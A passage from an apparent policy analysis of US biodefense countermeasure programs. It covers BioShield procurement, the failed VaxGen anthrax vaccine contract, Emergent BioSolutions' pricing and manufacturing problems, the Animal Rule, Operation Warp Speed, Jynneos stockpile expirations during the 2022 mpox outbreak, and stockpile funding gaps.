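Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. The department said it would move the money to vaccine types that stay effective as viruses mutate. In its announcement, the department did not discuss how fast developers can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus, which is a large part of the case for using the technology in biodefense.

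The August cuts mostly fell on development funding and on proposals that had not yet become contracts, so they are weak evidence that the government would break a BioShield promise to buy. Push funding would also be very wasteful if funders couldn't stop projects that aren't working. But the department gave a reason that applied to nearly a whole technology, rather than citing milestones that particular companies had missed. Better work can reduce a company's risk of missing a milestone, but it does little to reduce the risk that a new secretary will reject the company's field.

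The Global Health Technologies Coalition (2026), which lobbies for research funding, warned Congress that private investors might follow the government in withdrawing from mRNA. It also objected that BARDA's money for emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills passed after outbreaks, such as Ebola and Zika, had begun. This repeats the original market failure, in which buyers appear only after a disaster, because Congress provides most of the money once an outbreak is under way.

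### One buyer and one seller

BioShield's designers worried about companies that would face a single buyer. With anthrax vaccine, the government ended up facing a single seller.

That seller is Emergent BioSolutions, which bought the license for the vaccine from the State of Michigan in 1998 for $25 million. A dose cost about $3.35 on average in 1998, about $28 by 2010 and more than $30 by 2021, according to a letter the House Oversight Committee (2021) sent to the company's executives when it opened an investigation. Inflation alone would have raised the price to between $5 and $6. The committee wrote that the vaccine took up nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget for most of the 2010s.

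In 2009 the FDA extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four, which should have saved the government money by reducing how often it had to replace doses. Emergent used the change to raise its price and received about $30 million more for doses it had already delivered.

The committee alleged that this spending contributed to the shortages of respirators and ventilators in 2020. Robert Kadlec, whose 2013 paper defended BioShield, was by then head of ASPR and had consulted for Emergent until 2015. The letter quotes him as saying that spending less on anthrax vaccine would have left money for more respirators and ventilators. His statement supports the claim that anthrax vaccine crowded out other supplies, although the spending depended on how many doses officials chose to buy as well as the price they accepted.

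It is harder to say whether Emergent overcharged, because a factory that makes a specialized vaccine for one main customer has to recover all its costs from that customer. In its letter, the committee asked for the company's production costs, which it would have needed to tell a monopolist's markup from the expense of keeping such a factory open.

The dependence has since grown. BioShield first bought its botulism antitoxin and two anthrax treatments from Cangene and a company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline. Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent Annual Report 2025* lists all three as Emergent products, alongside two anthrax vaccines. The government does have other suppliers for some threats. Larsen lists another anthrax treatment from Elusys Therapeutics, and smallpox products from Bavarian Nordic and SIGA Technologies. The US government is also Emergent's largest customer, so neither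 can easily stop doing business with the other.

### The factories that stood idle

After the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late for much of the population, the government decided it needed standby factories as well as stockpiled products. In 2012 the health department founded three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Each was supposed to be able to make at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. Between pandemics, the centers would help other companies develop countermeasures and train workers.

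ASPR (2012) put the government's share of the founding contracts at about $400 million, with the centers paying 35% of construction costs. GAO later totaled the government's spending at each center.

| Center | Setup | Orders before COVID-19 | Capacity reserved for COVID-19 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | $137m | $32m | $506m | Contract ended in November 2021 |
| CSL Seqirus (originally Novartis), North Carolina | $90m | None | None | Left the program in 2018 |
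| Texas A&M University System | $177m | $1m | $272m | The only center still in the program at the end |

Before COVID-19, the orders were mostly for small batches of products such as ingredients for experimental Ebola and Zika vaccines. In 2018 a team from BARDA and the Pentagon found two of the centers using none of their available capacity and the third using 7%.

BARDA had expected drug companies to fill the factories with their own work. But the companies feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and the centers had no record of making FDA-approved countermeasures. That left BARDA's own orders, which averaged about $4 million a year for the whole program. BARDA and one of the centers told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. Keeping all three ready would have cost $90 million to $180 million a year, a large sum compared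 with BioShield's $255 million for 2014. BARDA asked for the money for 2018 through 2020, but the department left it out of its budgets. BARDA avoided officially declaring the centers ready to provide services because it would then have owed them fees it couldn't pay.

GAO distinguishes capacity (buildings and equipment) from capability (trained workers and quality controls that have been through real production). The government had paid for capacity but very little capability. When COVID-19 arrived, the government paid Emergent and Texas A&M to reserve their factories for vaccines, and the centers had to build their quality systems while preparing to produce at full scale.

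Officials had clear warnings about Emergent's plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, found that BARDA had identified "failure of quality systems" there on April 1, 2020. The FDA found untrained employees the same month. The Department of Health and Human Services still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May. In June, a senior Emergent executive wrote privately that it was "a huge understatement" to say the quality group had room to improve.

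In March 2021 Emergent told the government that it had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was making in the same plant. Production stopped from April to July. The FDA eventually released more than 180 million doses made before the stoppage. But *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, put the number of wasted doses at 525 million, including about 225 million made after the plant reopened. The contract ended in November 2021. The subcommittee's staff reported that Emergent had received $330 million under it, well below GAO's figure for reserved capacity, and neither report explains the difference.

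GAO blames the centers' poor performance largely on the years without regular work. That convincingly explains the missing experience and untested equipment, but more orders in 2015 would not obviously have prevented all the problems at Emergent. The House report also found that employees had removed tags marking possibly faulty batches just before an FDA visit, "to avoid drawing attention", according to an outside consultant.

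GAO reports that none of the centers could make vaccine reliably enough to supply the country, and that BARDA's audits found poor record keeping at the Texas center's main subcontractor. Texas A&M CIADM nevertheless calls the decision to put a center in Texas "an important success for the nation". Emergent sold its Baltimore plant in March 2025 for about $36.5 million but kept the right to buy manufacturing capacity there for a future pandemic.

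The department announced the end of the program in 2022. Its replacement, BioMaP, is a consortium that BARDA hopes will attract larger manufacturers. Their commercial work would keep their staff in practice, so BARDA would need to provide less regular funding. In early 2023 BioMaP had no dedicated funding, and one of the old centers warned that it would be an "on-paper" exercise without regular orders. GAO asked BARDA to plan for such risks, and considered the request met after BARDA showed it new procedures in 2025 and 2026. Those procedures help officials track a shortage of money or orders, but do not supply either.

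### What the guarantee bought

BioShield's defenders, including Kadlec and Larsen, argue that it produced medicines and vaccines that no ordinary market would have supported. The purchase record allows a rough check of this claim. By 2014 the department had committed $3.3 billion to a dozen products, and some of them clearly did not depend on the guarantee. Neupogen, Leukine and midazolam were already approved drugs with other uses. The department spent $252 million to buy stocks of them and fund some late development work toward their use against radiation sickness or nerve agents. Another $700 million went to Emergent's anthrax vaccine, which the FDA had first approved in 1970.

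The better evidence comes from five products that had no FDA approval for any use when the department bought them: two anthrax treatments, the botulism antitoxin, a smallpox antiviral, and a smallpox vaccine for people who can't safely take the older one. Together they account for $2.3 billion, or about 70% of the total. Federal research money had also helped make products like these possible, so the purchase guarantee wasn't solely responsible for them. But it is hard to see who else would have paid for 200,000 doses of botulism antitoxin.

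## How long did funded countermeasures take to arrive?

BioShield got products quickly when companies had already developed them. Products that still needed development took at least six years to win FDA approval, and the program's first contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, produced no doses. The FDA did not license an improved anthrax vaccine until July 2023, almost 22 years after the anthrax letters.

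### The VaxGen contract

In 2001 the United States had one licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax. It required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster, a schedule poorly suited to people who have just breathed in spores. According to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) wanted a replacement that needed no more than three doses. Pentagon researchers had found a candidate in the late 1980s. It used a purified anthrax protein made by genetically engineered cells, and it protected animals with fewer doses than BioThrax.

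NIAID paid two companies to develop vaccines of this kind, VaxGen in the United States and Avecia in Britain, so that the effort could continue if one failed. It reimbursed the companies' costs because nobody could yet estimate them reliably. VaxGen's second development contract was due to run until October 2006. It covered the phase 2 trials to determine the dose and tests of how long the vaccine stayed potent in storage.

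On November 4, 2004, the Department of Health and Human Services gave VaxGen a BioShield contract worth $877.5 million ($879 million in some later accounts) for 75 million doses, enough for 25 million people. The first 25 million doses were due within two years. At the time of the award, VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing phase 2 trials and had not completed the storage tests from its first development contract.

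The vaccine turned out to have a stability problem. In May 2006 the department gave VaxGen at least two more years to start deliveries. On November 3 the FDA put the company's next trial on hold, because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable enough. VaxGen then missed the contract's deadline for starting that trial, and the department canceled the contract in December.

GAO found mistakes by the department and the company, and confusion over what the FDA would require. The department's main mistake was buying too early. Its officials told GAO that they had been 80% to 90% confident of success, but they based this on their own impressions, without an objective measure of the vaccine's maturity. They later rated the vaccine on a standard scale of product readiness. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that level is usually five to eight years from completion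 and has about a 30% chance of succeeding.

The department defended the award, saying it had put four bidders through a rigorous technical evaluation, companies had earlier indicated the schedule was achievable, and VaxGen had submitted detailed plans projecting success. It also cited the urgency after the 2001 attacks. GAO replied that three years had passed by the time of the award, long enough to examine the risks. The department's point about VaxGen's plans is fair, since the company was much less confident than its plans implied. But NIAID, which belongs to the same department and was managing VaxGen's development work, thought it was too early for a BioShield purchase.

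VaxGen made the mistake of accepting terms it did not expect to meet, counting on the department to relax the schedule. A key company official told GAO that VaxGen had put its chance of success at 10% to 15%. At those odds, a payment of $877.5 million has an expected value of only $88 million to $132 million, before subtracting the cost of making the doses. VaxGen invested $175 million of its own, according to the chairman's opening remarks in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Can BioShield Effectively Procure Medical Countermeasures That Safeguard the Nation?* (2009), the record of an April 2007 hearing.

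VaxGen also lacked the staff to solve its technical problems. It never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientific officer left during the phase 2 trials. NIAID brought in a panel of outside experts. NIAID said it then offered to pay for experts to work with the company and VaxGen declined, but VaxGen said NIAID refused to fund the work the panel had recommended.

The regulatory problem was how much evidence the FDA would require before allowing the use of an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. The contract was based on the government distributing the vaccine under the rules for experimental drugs. Those rules require written consent from every recipient and the same reporting as a clinical trial, which would be very hard to manage for millions of people. The BioShield law created an easier route, the emergency use authorization. But the FDA wanted stronger evidence for a vaccine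 that might go to millions of healthy people, and it published its first draft guidance on this in June 2005, seven months after VaxGen signed the contract.

NIAID had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a license, but it read the guidance as describing one 85% to 90% of the way there. The department had also begun buying BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that its new vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out. VaxGen concluded that it now faced a higher standard. The department denied this but agreed that the new vaccine had become less likely to be used.

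The FDA deserves little of the blame. Congress had created emergency use authorizations only in July 2004, so the agency had less than four months to explain them before VaxGen signed its contract. VaxGen did not ask what data it would need until December 2005, and the FDA answered the following month. The two-year deadline was probably the biggest problem, because it left no time to fix an unstable vaccine or run extra tests, and vaccine development often requires both.

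GAO recommended that the department set out all critical requirements, including how it planned to use a product, before signing future contracts. The department agreed in principle but said nobody can know the exact regulatory specifications years before a product is licensed. GAO accepted this and argued that it made changing requirements a serious risk under a fixed price and a two-year deadline. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented", saying the department had taken some steps but not enough.

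### The vaccine that arrived

The improved vaccine, Cyfendus, came from Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of BioThrax. It is less ambitious than the one VaxGen promised. The FDA's review of the application, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Khurana, 2023), explains that Cyfendus combines the active ingredient of BioThrax with a short piece of synthetic DNA that strengthens the immune response. People need two doses, two weeks apart.

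By the time of the review, the FDA had also approved BioThrax for use after exposure, given as three doses over four weeks. The old vaccine therefore already met NIAID's original limit of three doses. The final dose of Cyfendus is given two weeks earlier. Both vaccines are licensed only for people aged 18 to 65.

Almost nine years passed between the 2001 anthrax attacks and the start of Emergent's clinical program for Cyfendus in 2010. The company signed a $1.5 billion development and purchase contract with BARDA in 2016, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA approves Emergent BioSolutions anthrax vaccine* (2023). It began delivering doses in 2019, before approval. An improved vaccine therefore reached the stockpile about 18 years after the attacks, and only about half of that time went into developing it.

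South Korea became the first country to approve a recombinant anthrax vaccine, the same type as VaxGen's, when its regulator cleared Barythrax on April 8, 2025 (Chu, 2025, *South Korea clears world's first recombinant anthrax vaccine*). The drug company GC Biopharma had developed it with the country's disease control agency and applied for approval in October 2023, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *GC Biopharma Receives MFDS Approval for Recombinant Anthrax Vaccine*. GC Biopharma (2025) announced the first shipment, for the Korean national stockpile, that December, 19 years after VaxGen's first doses had been due.

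### The rest of the BioShield portfolio

VaxGen was an extreme case, but other BioShield products were slow too. The table compares products the FDA had already approved when the government bought them with products still in development. The delivery column gives each product's status in June 2007, three years into the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.

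| Product | First contract | Delivered by June 2007 | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid potassium iodide, for radioactive iodine | March 2005 | One of two contracts complete | Before purchase |
| BioThrax anthrax vaccine | May 2005 | 9 million of 10 million doses | 1970 |
| DTPA, for radioactive particles in the body | February 2006 | All | Before purchase |
| Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment | June 2006 | None | 2012 |
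| Botulism antitoxin | June 2006 | None | 2013 |
| Anthrax immune globulin, an anthrax treatment | July 2006 | None | 2015 |
| Smallpox vaccine for people who can't take the older one | June 2007 | None | 2019 |
| Smallpox antiviral | May 2011 | Not yet under contract | 2018 |

The products that were already approved arrived within about two years. The Congressional Research Service questioned why the department had used BioShield for them, since it could have bought them through the stockpile's ordinary purchasing. The five products that were not yet approved took six to twelve years to go from first contract to approval.

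The time to approval overstates how long the country went without protection. Raxibacumab and the botulism antitoxin both entered the stockpile before the FDA approved them, and the government could have used them under an emergency authorization. The approval times also leave out the years of research before the contracts. Even so, they aren't unusual for the industry. GAO noted that developing a vaccine can take 15 years, and a congressman at the 2007 hearing said a typical drug takes 12.5 years.

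### Why development is slow

Researchers normally test a vaccine by giving it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then comparing how many in each group fall ill. Anthrax is too rare for this kind of trial to be practical. The 2001 anthrax letters made 22 people ill in a country of about 285 million. Even if that happened every year, a placebo group of 15,000 people would have about one case every 860 years. Deliberately infecting volunteers would be unethical, because inhaled anthrax kills at least two-thirds of patients even with treatment.

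The FDA therefore allows companies to prove that such products work by testing them in animals, under a regulation known as the Animal Rule. Companies still have to test safety in people. For Cyfendus, the argument from animals to people had four steps:

1. Researchers exposed animals to anthrax and compared their survival with their levels of antibodies that neutralize anthrax toxin.
2. They worked out the antibody level that corresponded to 70% survival. On the scale of the test they used, it was 0.56 in rabbits and 0.29 in non-human primates.
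3. Emergent vaccinated healthy volunteers and measured the same antibodies in their blood.
4. The FDA inferred that the vaccine would protect people who reached the target level, which it set at the higher figure of 0.56.

The comparison works because the test measures how well antibodies neutralize the toxin, whatever species they come from. But the comparison assumes that a given level of antibodies protects a person about as well as it protects a rabbit, which nobody has been able to check. When the FDA (2023) licensed Cyfendus, it required Emergent to study how well the vaccine works in people after a mass exposure, with a completion date "To be determined should an event occur".

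Under the Animal Rule, developers avoid an impossible trial, but they need an animal that gets the disease in roughly the way people do and a test that gives comparable results across species. Emergent had a head start because the 0.56 target came from an earlier rabbit study of BioThrax. Developers working on less familiar diseases may have to wait for such tools. According to ASPR, the National Institutes of Health plans to establish and refine a primate model for newer strains of mpox so that companies can test products well enough to support approval. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* describes another BioShield product approved under the Animal Rule.

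Manufacturing causes other delays. A vaccine is a complex biological product, and a change in how a factory makes it can change how well it works. Companies therefore have to control and test the whole process as well as the finished doses. Small companies often lack the experience to move from small test batches to a full-sized factory while keeping the quality constant.

Money shortens some of these steps much more than others:

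| Step | Does more money shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Finding a product that works | Often. A funder can back several candidates at once instead of waiting for one to fail. |
| Scaling up production | Partly. A funder can pay for factories and doses before the trials finish, but experienced staff are harder to buy. |
| Safety and dosing trials | Partly. More sites can recruit volunteers faster, but the Cyfendus trials followed people for up to a year after their last dose. |
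| Showing that it works in people | Only if enough people are catching the disease. |
| Showing how long it keeps | Hardly. The 48-month shelf life of Cyfendus rests on doses that Emergent stored for 48 months. |
| FDA review | Little. GAO put the typical time at ten months, or six for a priority product. |
| Agreeing on requirements | No. Agencies have to decide how they would use the product. |

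Funders can also save time by overlapping the steps. For example, Emergent delivered doses of Cyfendus while it was still testing how long they would keep. The FDA took 15 months to review Cyfendus after Emergent submitted the final part of its application, but the stockpile was already receiving doses. The same overlap might have worked for VaxGen if its contract had paid for further development and allowed several more years.

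### What the 110 approvals show

Supporters of the program can point to BARDA's 110 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances. ASPR reported a total of 42 in 2018, and BARDA reported 56 in December 2020. The total was 86 in January 2024. It has grown by roughly ten a year since the end of 2020.

This is good evidence that, despite VaxGen's failure, BARDA can repeatedly get products through the FDA. The list includes the world's first approved smallpox treatment and a treatment for radiation injury, along with diagnostic tests and products with ordinary medical uses, such as new antibiotics. The smallpox and radiation treatments are better evidence of what the program achieved, because few companies would have developed them without a government buyer.

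The count of approvals does not show how long each product took. Suppose an agency starts 20 products a year, half of them fail, and the rest take ten years each. After the first decade it will report ten approvals every year, but a product for a newly recognized threat will still take ten years. The count also leaves out the failures, so it can't show how much the government spent for each success.

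*Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023) finds that the program is weakest on timing. It notes that before COVID-19, most of the BARDA-supported products licensed against biological threats were for influenza, Ebola and Zika, which had all caused recent emergencies. Some of these products arrived too late to change the course of the epidemic, or without large-scale production.

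### Why Operation Warp Speed was faster

Operation Warp Speed is the clearest exception to this record. It took COVID-19 vaccines from research to public use in less than a year, which would just fit within the 12-month adaptation buffer assumed in the first section's example. A biodefense program could reproduce only some of the advantages that made this speed possible.

Much of the research behind Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was done before 2020. Developers can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions it carries. NIAID had worked with Moderna to show how versatile this method was, and BARDA had supported the company's Zika vaccine. O'Leary and colleagues found little sign that the two agencies had coordinated this work. A fair comparison with the anthrax vaccines would include those earlier years.

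The government also paid for manufacturing before it knew which vaccines would work. Companies began large-scale production while laboratory studies and clinical trials continued, so doses were ready soon after the FDA authorized them. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been wasted. The department had also tried to overlap development and production with VaxGen, but it chose a single company and would pay only on delivery. Warp Speed backed several vaccines, committed billions of dollars to advance purchases, and dropped the less promising candidates as others moved ahead.

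Clear leadership also helped. Warp Speed gave each vaccine a manager with the authority to move it to the next stage and release money quickly. O'Leary and colleagues contrast this with PHEMCE, which they call a "conductorless orchestra" because its agencies often did excellent work but didn't coordinate it. Vaccine developers told them they preferred Warp Speed's structure. The VaxGen purchase might have gone differently under such a manager, who would have had to reconcile NIAID's doubts with the buyers' optimism.

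The remaining advantage was that COVID-19 was spreading widely, so trials could show within months that the vaccines protected people. Suppose 1% of a placebo group of 15,000 people, or 150 people, catch COVID-19 during a trial. A vaccine that prevents 90% of cases would leave about 15 cases in a vaccinated group of the same size, a difference far too large to be due to chance. More money could not have made such trials possible for anthrax or smallpox, because almost nobody was catching them.

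The same approach could work against an engineered virus that spread widely, since the outbreak would provide the cases. But the trials would produce results only after many people had fallen ill. An attack with an agent that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, could be over before a trial began, so developers would still need to do the animal studies in advance.

Warp Speed also did not last. Once the first vaccines were ready, it turned to buying and distributing them. O'Leary and colleagues criticize the government for not putting similar effort into next-generation vaccines, such as nasal ones, which they say progressed more slowly. They propose a permanent program to keep several adaptable technologies ready, each with enough manufacturing capacity to supply a large clinical trial. The factories would make other products between emergencies.

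## What happened to the stockpiles after they were bought?

Medicines and vaccines expire, so a government that wants to keep a stockpile has to go on buying it. If the doses are of evenly mixed ages, the number it must replace each year is:

annual replacement = doses held / shelf life in years

Jynneos, the smallpox vaccine for people who can't safely take the older one, shows how large this cost can be. It also protects against mpox. Becker's Hospital Review, summarizing a New York Times investigation from August 2022, reported that about 28 million doses in the American stockpile had expired. The original frozen version lasted three years, so keeping that many usable doses in stock would take about 9.3 million new ones a year.

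The government probably never had 28 million usable doses at one time. BioCentury's *Bavarian Nordic, U.S. Department of Health and Human Services infectious news* (2013) reported that the Danish manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, had delivered 20 million doses and that BARDA had ordered 8 million more to keep the stock at 20 million. The 28 million therefore looks like the total delivered over several years, starting in 2010. Keeping 20 million doses in date takes about 6.7 million new doses a year, so the extra 8 million were enough for about 14 months.

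BARDA agreed to pay up to $228 million for those 8 million doses, or $28.50 each. At that price, a stock of 20 million would cost $190 million a year to maintain, three-quarters of what Congress gave all of BioShield for 2014. According to CPHI Online's *Bavarian Nordic Receives Order for Imvamune Smallpox Vaccine from the US Government*, the government's long-term aim was to protect 66 million people, which takes 132 million doses at two each. The table shows how shelf life affects the cost of maintaining a stock at the 2013 price, though larger orders would presumably cost less per dose.

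| Shelf life (illustrative) | Yearly cost of keeping 20 million doses | Yearly cost of keeping 132 million doses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $190m | $1,254m |
| 5 years | $114m | $752m |
| 10 years | $57m | $376m |

### Waiting for a better vaccine

BARDA had good reason, then, to pay for a freeze-dried version of Jynneos that would last longer. In 2015 it ordered $133 million of bulk vaccine (vaccine not yet put into vials), which Bavarian Nordic would store and freeze-dry later. CPHI Online reported that clinical development was complete and that the company expected to finish moving the process to a commercial production line by the end of the year.

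The FDA approved the freeze-dried version on March 31, 2025, more than nine years after that date. Bavarian Nordic (2025) did not apply until May 2024, so the FDA's review accounts for less than a year of the delay.

Meanwhile, Becker's Hospital Review reports that all 28 million frozen doses had expired by 2017 and that officials repeatedly chose not to replace them. They put their limited budget into the freeze-dried version instead. In 2015, when the new vaccine seemed close, this made sense because it avoided buying doses that would soon be obsolete. It became harder to defend as the delay grew. Buying one million frozen doses a year, for about $28.5 million at the 2013 price, would have kept three million unexpired doses in stock.

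### What was left when mpox arrived

The first American case of the 2022 mpox outbreak was found on May 18, when the stockpile had about 2,400 usable doses of Jynneos, enough for 1,200 people. Some accounts give this figure in vials, because at the time each vial held one standard dose. On August 9, the FDA issued an emergency authorization that allowed smaller doses, injected into the skin. ASPR then assumed that every vial would provide five doses. Senator Richard Burr objected that some states were getting fewer, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox* (2024), the record of a September 2022 hearing.

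Dawn O'Connell, who ran ASPR at the time, defended its preparations at the hearing. In her written testimony, *Stopping the Spread of Monkeypox* (O'Connell, 2022), she explained that the 2,400 doses were only the supply kept ready for immediate use. The government owned much more vaccine, which Bavarian Nordic was storing.

| Form of the vaccine | Amount when the outbreak began | When it became available |
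|---|---|---|
| Vials in the US stockpile | 2,400 | First shipment on May 22 |
| Frozen vials at the manufacturer | 1.4 million | Mostly from mid-July |
| Bulk vaccine | Enough for 16.5 million vials | First new vials expected in the fall |

ASPR also ordered from this reserve early. It requested 36,000 vials when the country had two known cases, another 36,000 at 13 cases, and 300,000 more at 35.

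O'Connell's account is a good answer to the charge that the government had let its supply fall to 2,400 doses, but the reserve was slow to reach patients. *The Feds Monkey Around With Monkeypox*, an opinion article in Reason, notes that the FDA insisted on its own inspection before vaccine could be imported. Most of a batch of 300,000 doses did not arrive until mid-July, and local health agencies could not request the next 786,000 until the end of the month. By August 1 the country had reported more than 5,000 cases.

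The bulk vaccine took even longer because a factory had to put it into vials. The Washington Examiner's *How badly did Biden botch monkeypox response* cites sources who blamed the health department for not asking Bavarian Nordic to start this work early in the outbreak. ASPR eventually ordered 5.5 million vials. In mid-September, O'Connell expected the first within weeks and the rest by early 2023.

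Distribution was also a problem. Supplies from the stockpile had usually gone to no more than five places in each state or other jurisdiction, an arrangement better suited to a hurricane than to a nationwide vaccination campaign. Senator Patty Murray, who chaired the hearing, said some shipments had gone to the wrong state and others had spoiled because they were kept at the wrong temperature.

Murray also pointed out that tests, treatments and vaccines existed before the outbreak because of decades of smallpox research. The stockpile had more than 1.7 million courses of a smallpox antiviral that doctors could use for mpox under a special protocol. "Our planning was for smallpox," BARDA's director, Gary Disbrow, told the Times. That planning gave the country a suitable vaccine, but the government had not kept enough ready to use.

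Rebuilding the reserve has taken years. In August 2024 BARDA placed a $156.8 million order, mostly to replace some of the bulk vaccine used in 2022 (Outsourced Pharma, *Bavarian Nordic Receives USD 156.8 Million From The U.S. Government*, 2024). In May 2025 it ordered $143.6 million of freeze-dried doses (Pharma Manufacturing, *US exercises $144M option for freeze-dried mpox vaccine supply*, 2025). Nordic Life Science's *Bavarian Nordic awarded contract options from US Government* (2026) reports another $97 million in options, again mostly for bulk vaccine. Bavarian Nordic expects to deliver the last of 11.5 million freeze-dried doses in 2027, twenty years after its first BioShield contract.

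### The anthrax vaccine that nobody used

A stockpile loses fewer doses to expiration if someone else can use the older ones. In 2007 GAO proposed sharing doses of the anthrax vaccine BioThrax with the military. The stockpile had about 10 million doses, and the military, the only other large user, vaccinated troops going to high-threat areas. Under GAO's plan, the military would take the oldest doses from a shared inventory and the manufacturer would replace them with fresh ones.

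GAO estimated that more than $100 million of BioThrax a year could go to waste unless the civilian stockpile transferred expiring doses to the military. The Department of Health and Human Services called this inaccurate and said the transfers would save up to $25 million a year. GAO replied that the department had given no basis for its figure, and that the Pentagon had bought about $55 million of BioThrax in the 2006 contract year. The Pentagon supported the plan in part but warned that it could use only a fraction of the expiring doses, because the civilian stockpile was far larger than the military's annual needs.

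GAO's $100 million is best understood as the value of the vaccine reaching its expiration date. Rotation could have saved at most about $55 million of that if the military bought at the 2006 rate. GAO acknowledged that saving close to $100 million would also require reconsidering how large the stockpile needed to be.

The health department also objected to treating expired doses as wasted money. This was a fair objection, because the vaccine, like insurance, was useful even if no attack came. GAO agreed that expiration alone was not waste, but it criticized the department for letting doses expire while another part of the government was buying the same vaccine.

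The two departments had discussed rotation in 2004 but ran into legal and budget problems. The departments protected the manufacturer from lawsuits under different laws, and ASPR doubted that the Pentagon could transfer money to pay for the doses. GAO thought the departments could solve both problems, and the Pentagon said it already bought a smallpox vaccine from the health department this way.

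Rotation also requires planning well ahead. On September 6, 2024, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which funds clinics for people with little or no insurance, offered those clinics free Jynneos from the stockpile. The doses would expire on October 31 (HRSA, 2024). Patients need two doses four weeks apart, so anyone relying on this supply had to get the first dose by October 3.

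### The respirators that were not replaced

Stockpiles also shrink when governments use them. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the Strategic National Stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles. The government never replaced most of them. Officials gave priority to drugs and vaccines that had no commercial market, whereas hospitals could normally buy respirators themselves.

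In early 2020 the stockpile had roughly 12 million N95s, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Replacing all 85 million would have covered only about 2% of that need. It would still have given hospitals more time while manufacturers increased production. A budget for upkeep therefore has to cover what the government uses in emergencies as well as what expires:

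annual replacement = (doses held / shelf life) + doses used

### Making stock last longer

An expiration date marks how long the manufacturer has shown that a product keeps. Many products last longer, so the Defense Department and the FDA set up the Shelf Life Extension Program in 1986. The FDA tests samples from federal stockpiles and extends the dates of batches that are still good. In 2006 FDA researchers reported that 88% of the roughly 3,000 batches tested had qualified for at least one more year, with an average extension of five and a half years.

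The savings from longer shelf lives can be large. In 2007 the stockpile had more than 40 million courses of antibiotics for anthrax. If they lasted five years, the government would have to replace 8 million courses a year. Extending their shelf life by another five and a half years would reduce that to about 3.8 million.

Vaccines usually benefit less from shelf-life extensions, because they are less stable than ordinary drugs and FDA rules allow extensions only in limited circumstances. During the mpox outbreak, the FDA considered whether some expired doses of the Jynneos vaccine were still usable. Endpoints News' *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses* cites Bavarian Nordic's chief executive, who thought about half a million doses might still be usable. That was less than 2% of what the company had delivered.

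A longer shelf life also means fewer sales for the manufacturer, which may want a higher price in return, as Emergent did for BioThrax. BARDA's current Jynneos contract pays Bavarian Nordic extra for demonstrating a longer shelf life.

Another remedy is to have the vendor manage the inventory. The vendor keeps the government's reserve together with its commercial stock, sells the oldest units to its regular customers and replaces them with new ones. This prevents expiration completely only if those customers buy at least as much as would otherwise expire. For example, a reserve of 10 million respirators with a five-year shelf life needs customers who buy 2 million a year. The arrangement suits antibiotics and respirators but can't work for botulism antitoxin, which has almost no other buyers.

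Storing a product at the factory is not enough to get this benefit. Bavarian Nordic held the government's Jynneos in Denmark but had no large commercial market through which to rotate it, so the vaccine kept aging. It was also farther from the patients who might need it.

### More products on a flat budget

The stockpile's costs rise when BARDA succeeds in developing countermeasures, because the stockpile takes over the upkeep of approved products. ASPR shifted upkeep of the botulism antitoxin and an anthrax treatment to the stockpile in fiscal year 2025, and it expects to shift up to 11 more products by 2029. In the PHEMCE multiyear budget of July 2026, ASPR estimates the cost of replacing expired stock of all 13 at $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029.

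Congress has not increased the stockpile's funding to match. It provided $980 million in both 2024 and 2025, and $1 billion in 2026. If funding stays at that level, the 13 products alone would take up about 95% of the budget in 2029. ASPR warns that the country may lose products that have no other market, along with the money it spent developing them.

ASPR itself says these estimates are uncertain. The product-by-product figures add up to $2.8 billion over five years, but the accompanying text gives the cost of moving and replenishing products as $854 million, without explaining the difference. ASPR also reduced its earlier estimates for Jynneos, the anthrax vaccine Cyfendus and two Ebola treatments, partly because they were out of line with past appropriations. For these four products, the budget shows less than the full cost of meeting the government's own requirements.

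ASPR estimates that the whole countermeasure effort, from basic research to stockpiling, will need $66.9 billion for 2025 through 2029, $4 billion less than in its previous plan. If funding stays flat, the effort would fall $33.5 billion short. BARDA, which funds development, accounts for $27.9 billion of that shortfall, and the stockpile accounts for $4.2 billion.

The whole funding gap falls in the last three years, 2027 through 2029. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* calculates that the agencies want $53.3 billion for those years, compared with about $20 billion under flat funding. BARDA's share alone would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The agency probably could not increase its spending that much in one year, because few companies work in this field.

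ASPR describes the figures as the agencies' professional judgment, made without regard to competing priorities. The agencies that produced the estimates would also receive the money, so they have a reason to overestimate. Prashant Yadav, an expert on countermeasure manufacturing at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the budget lacks a cohesive plan.

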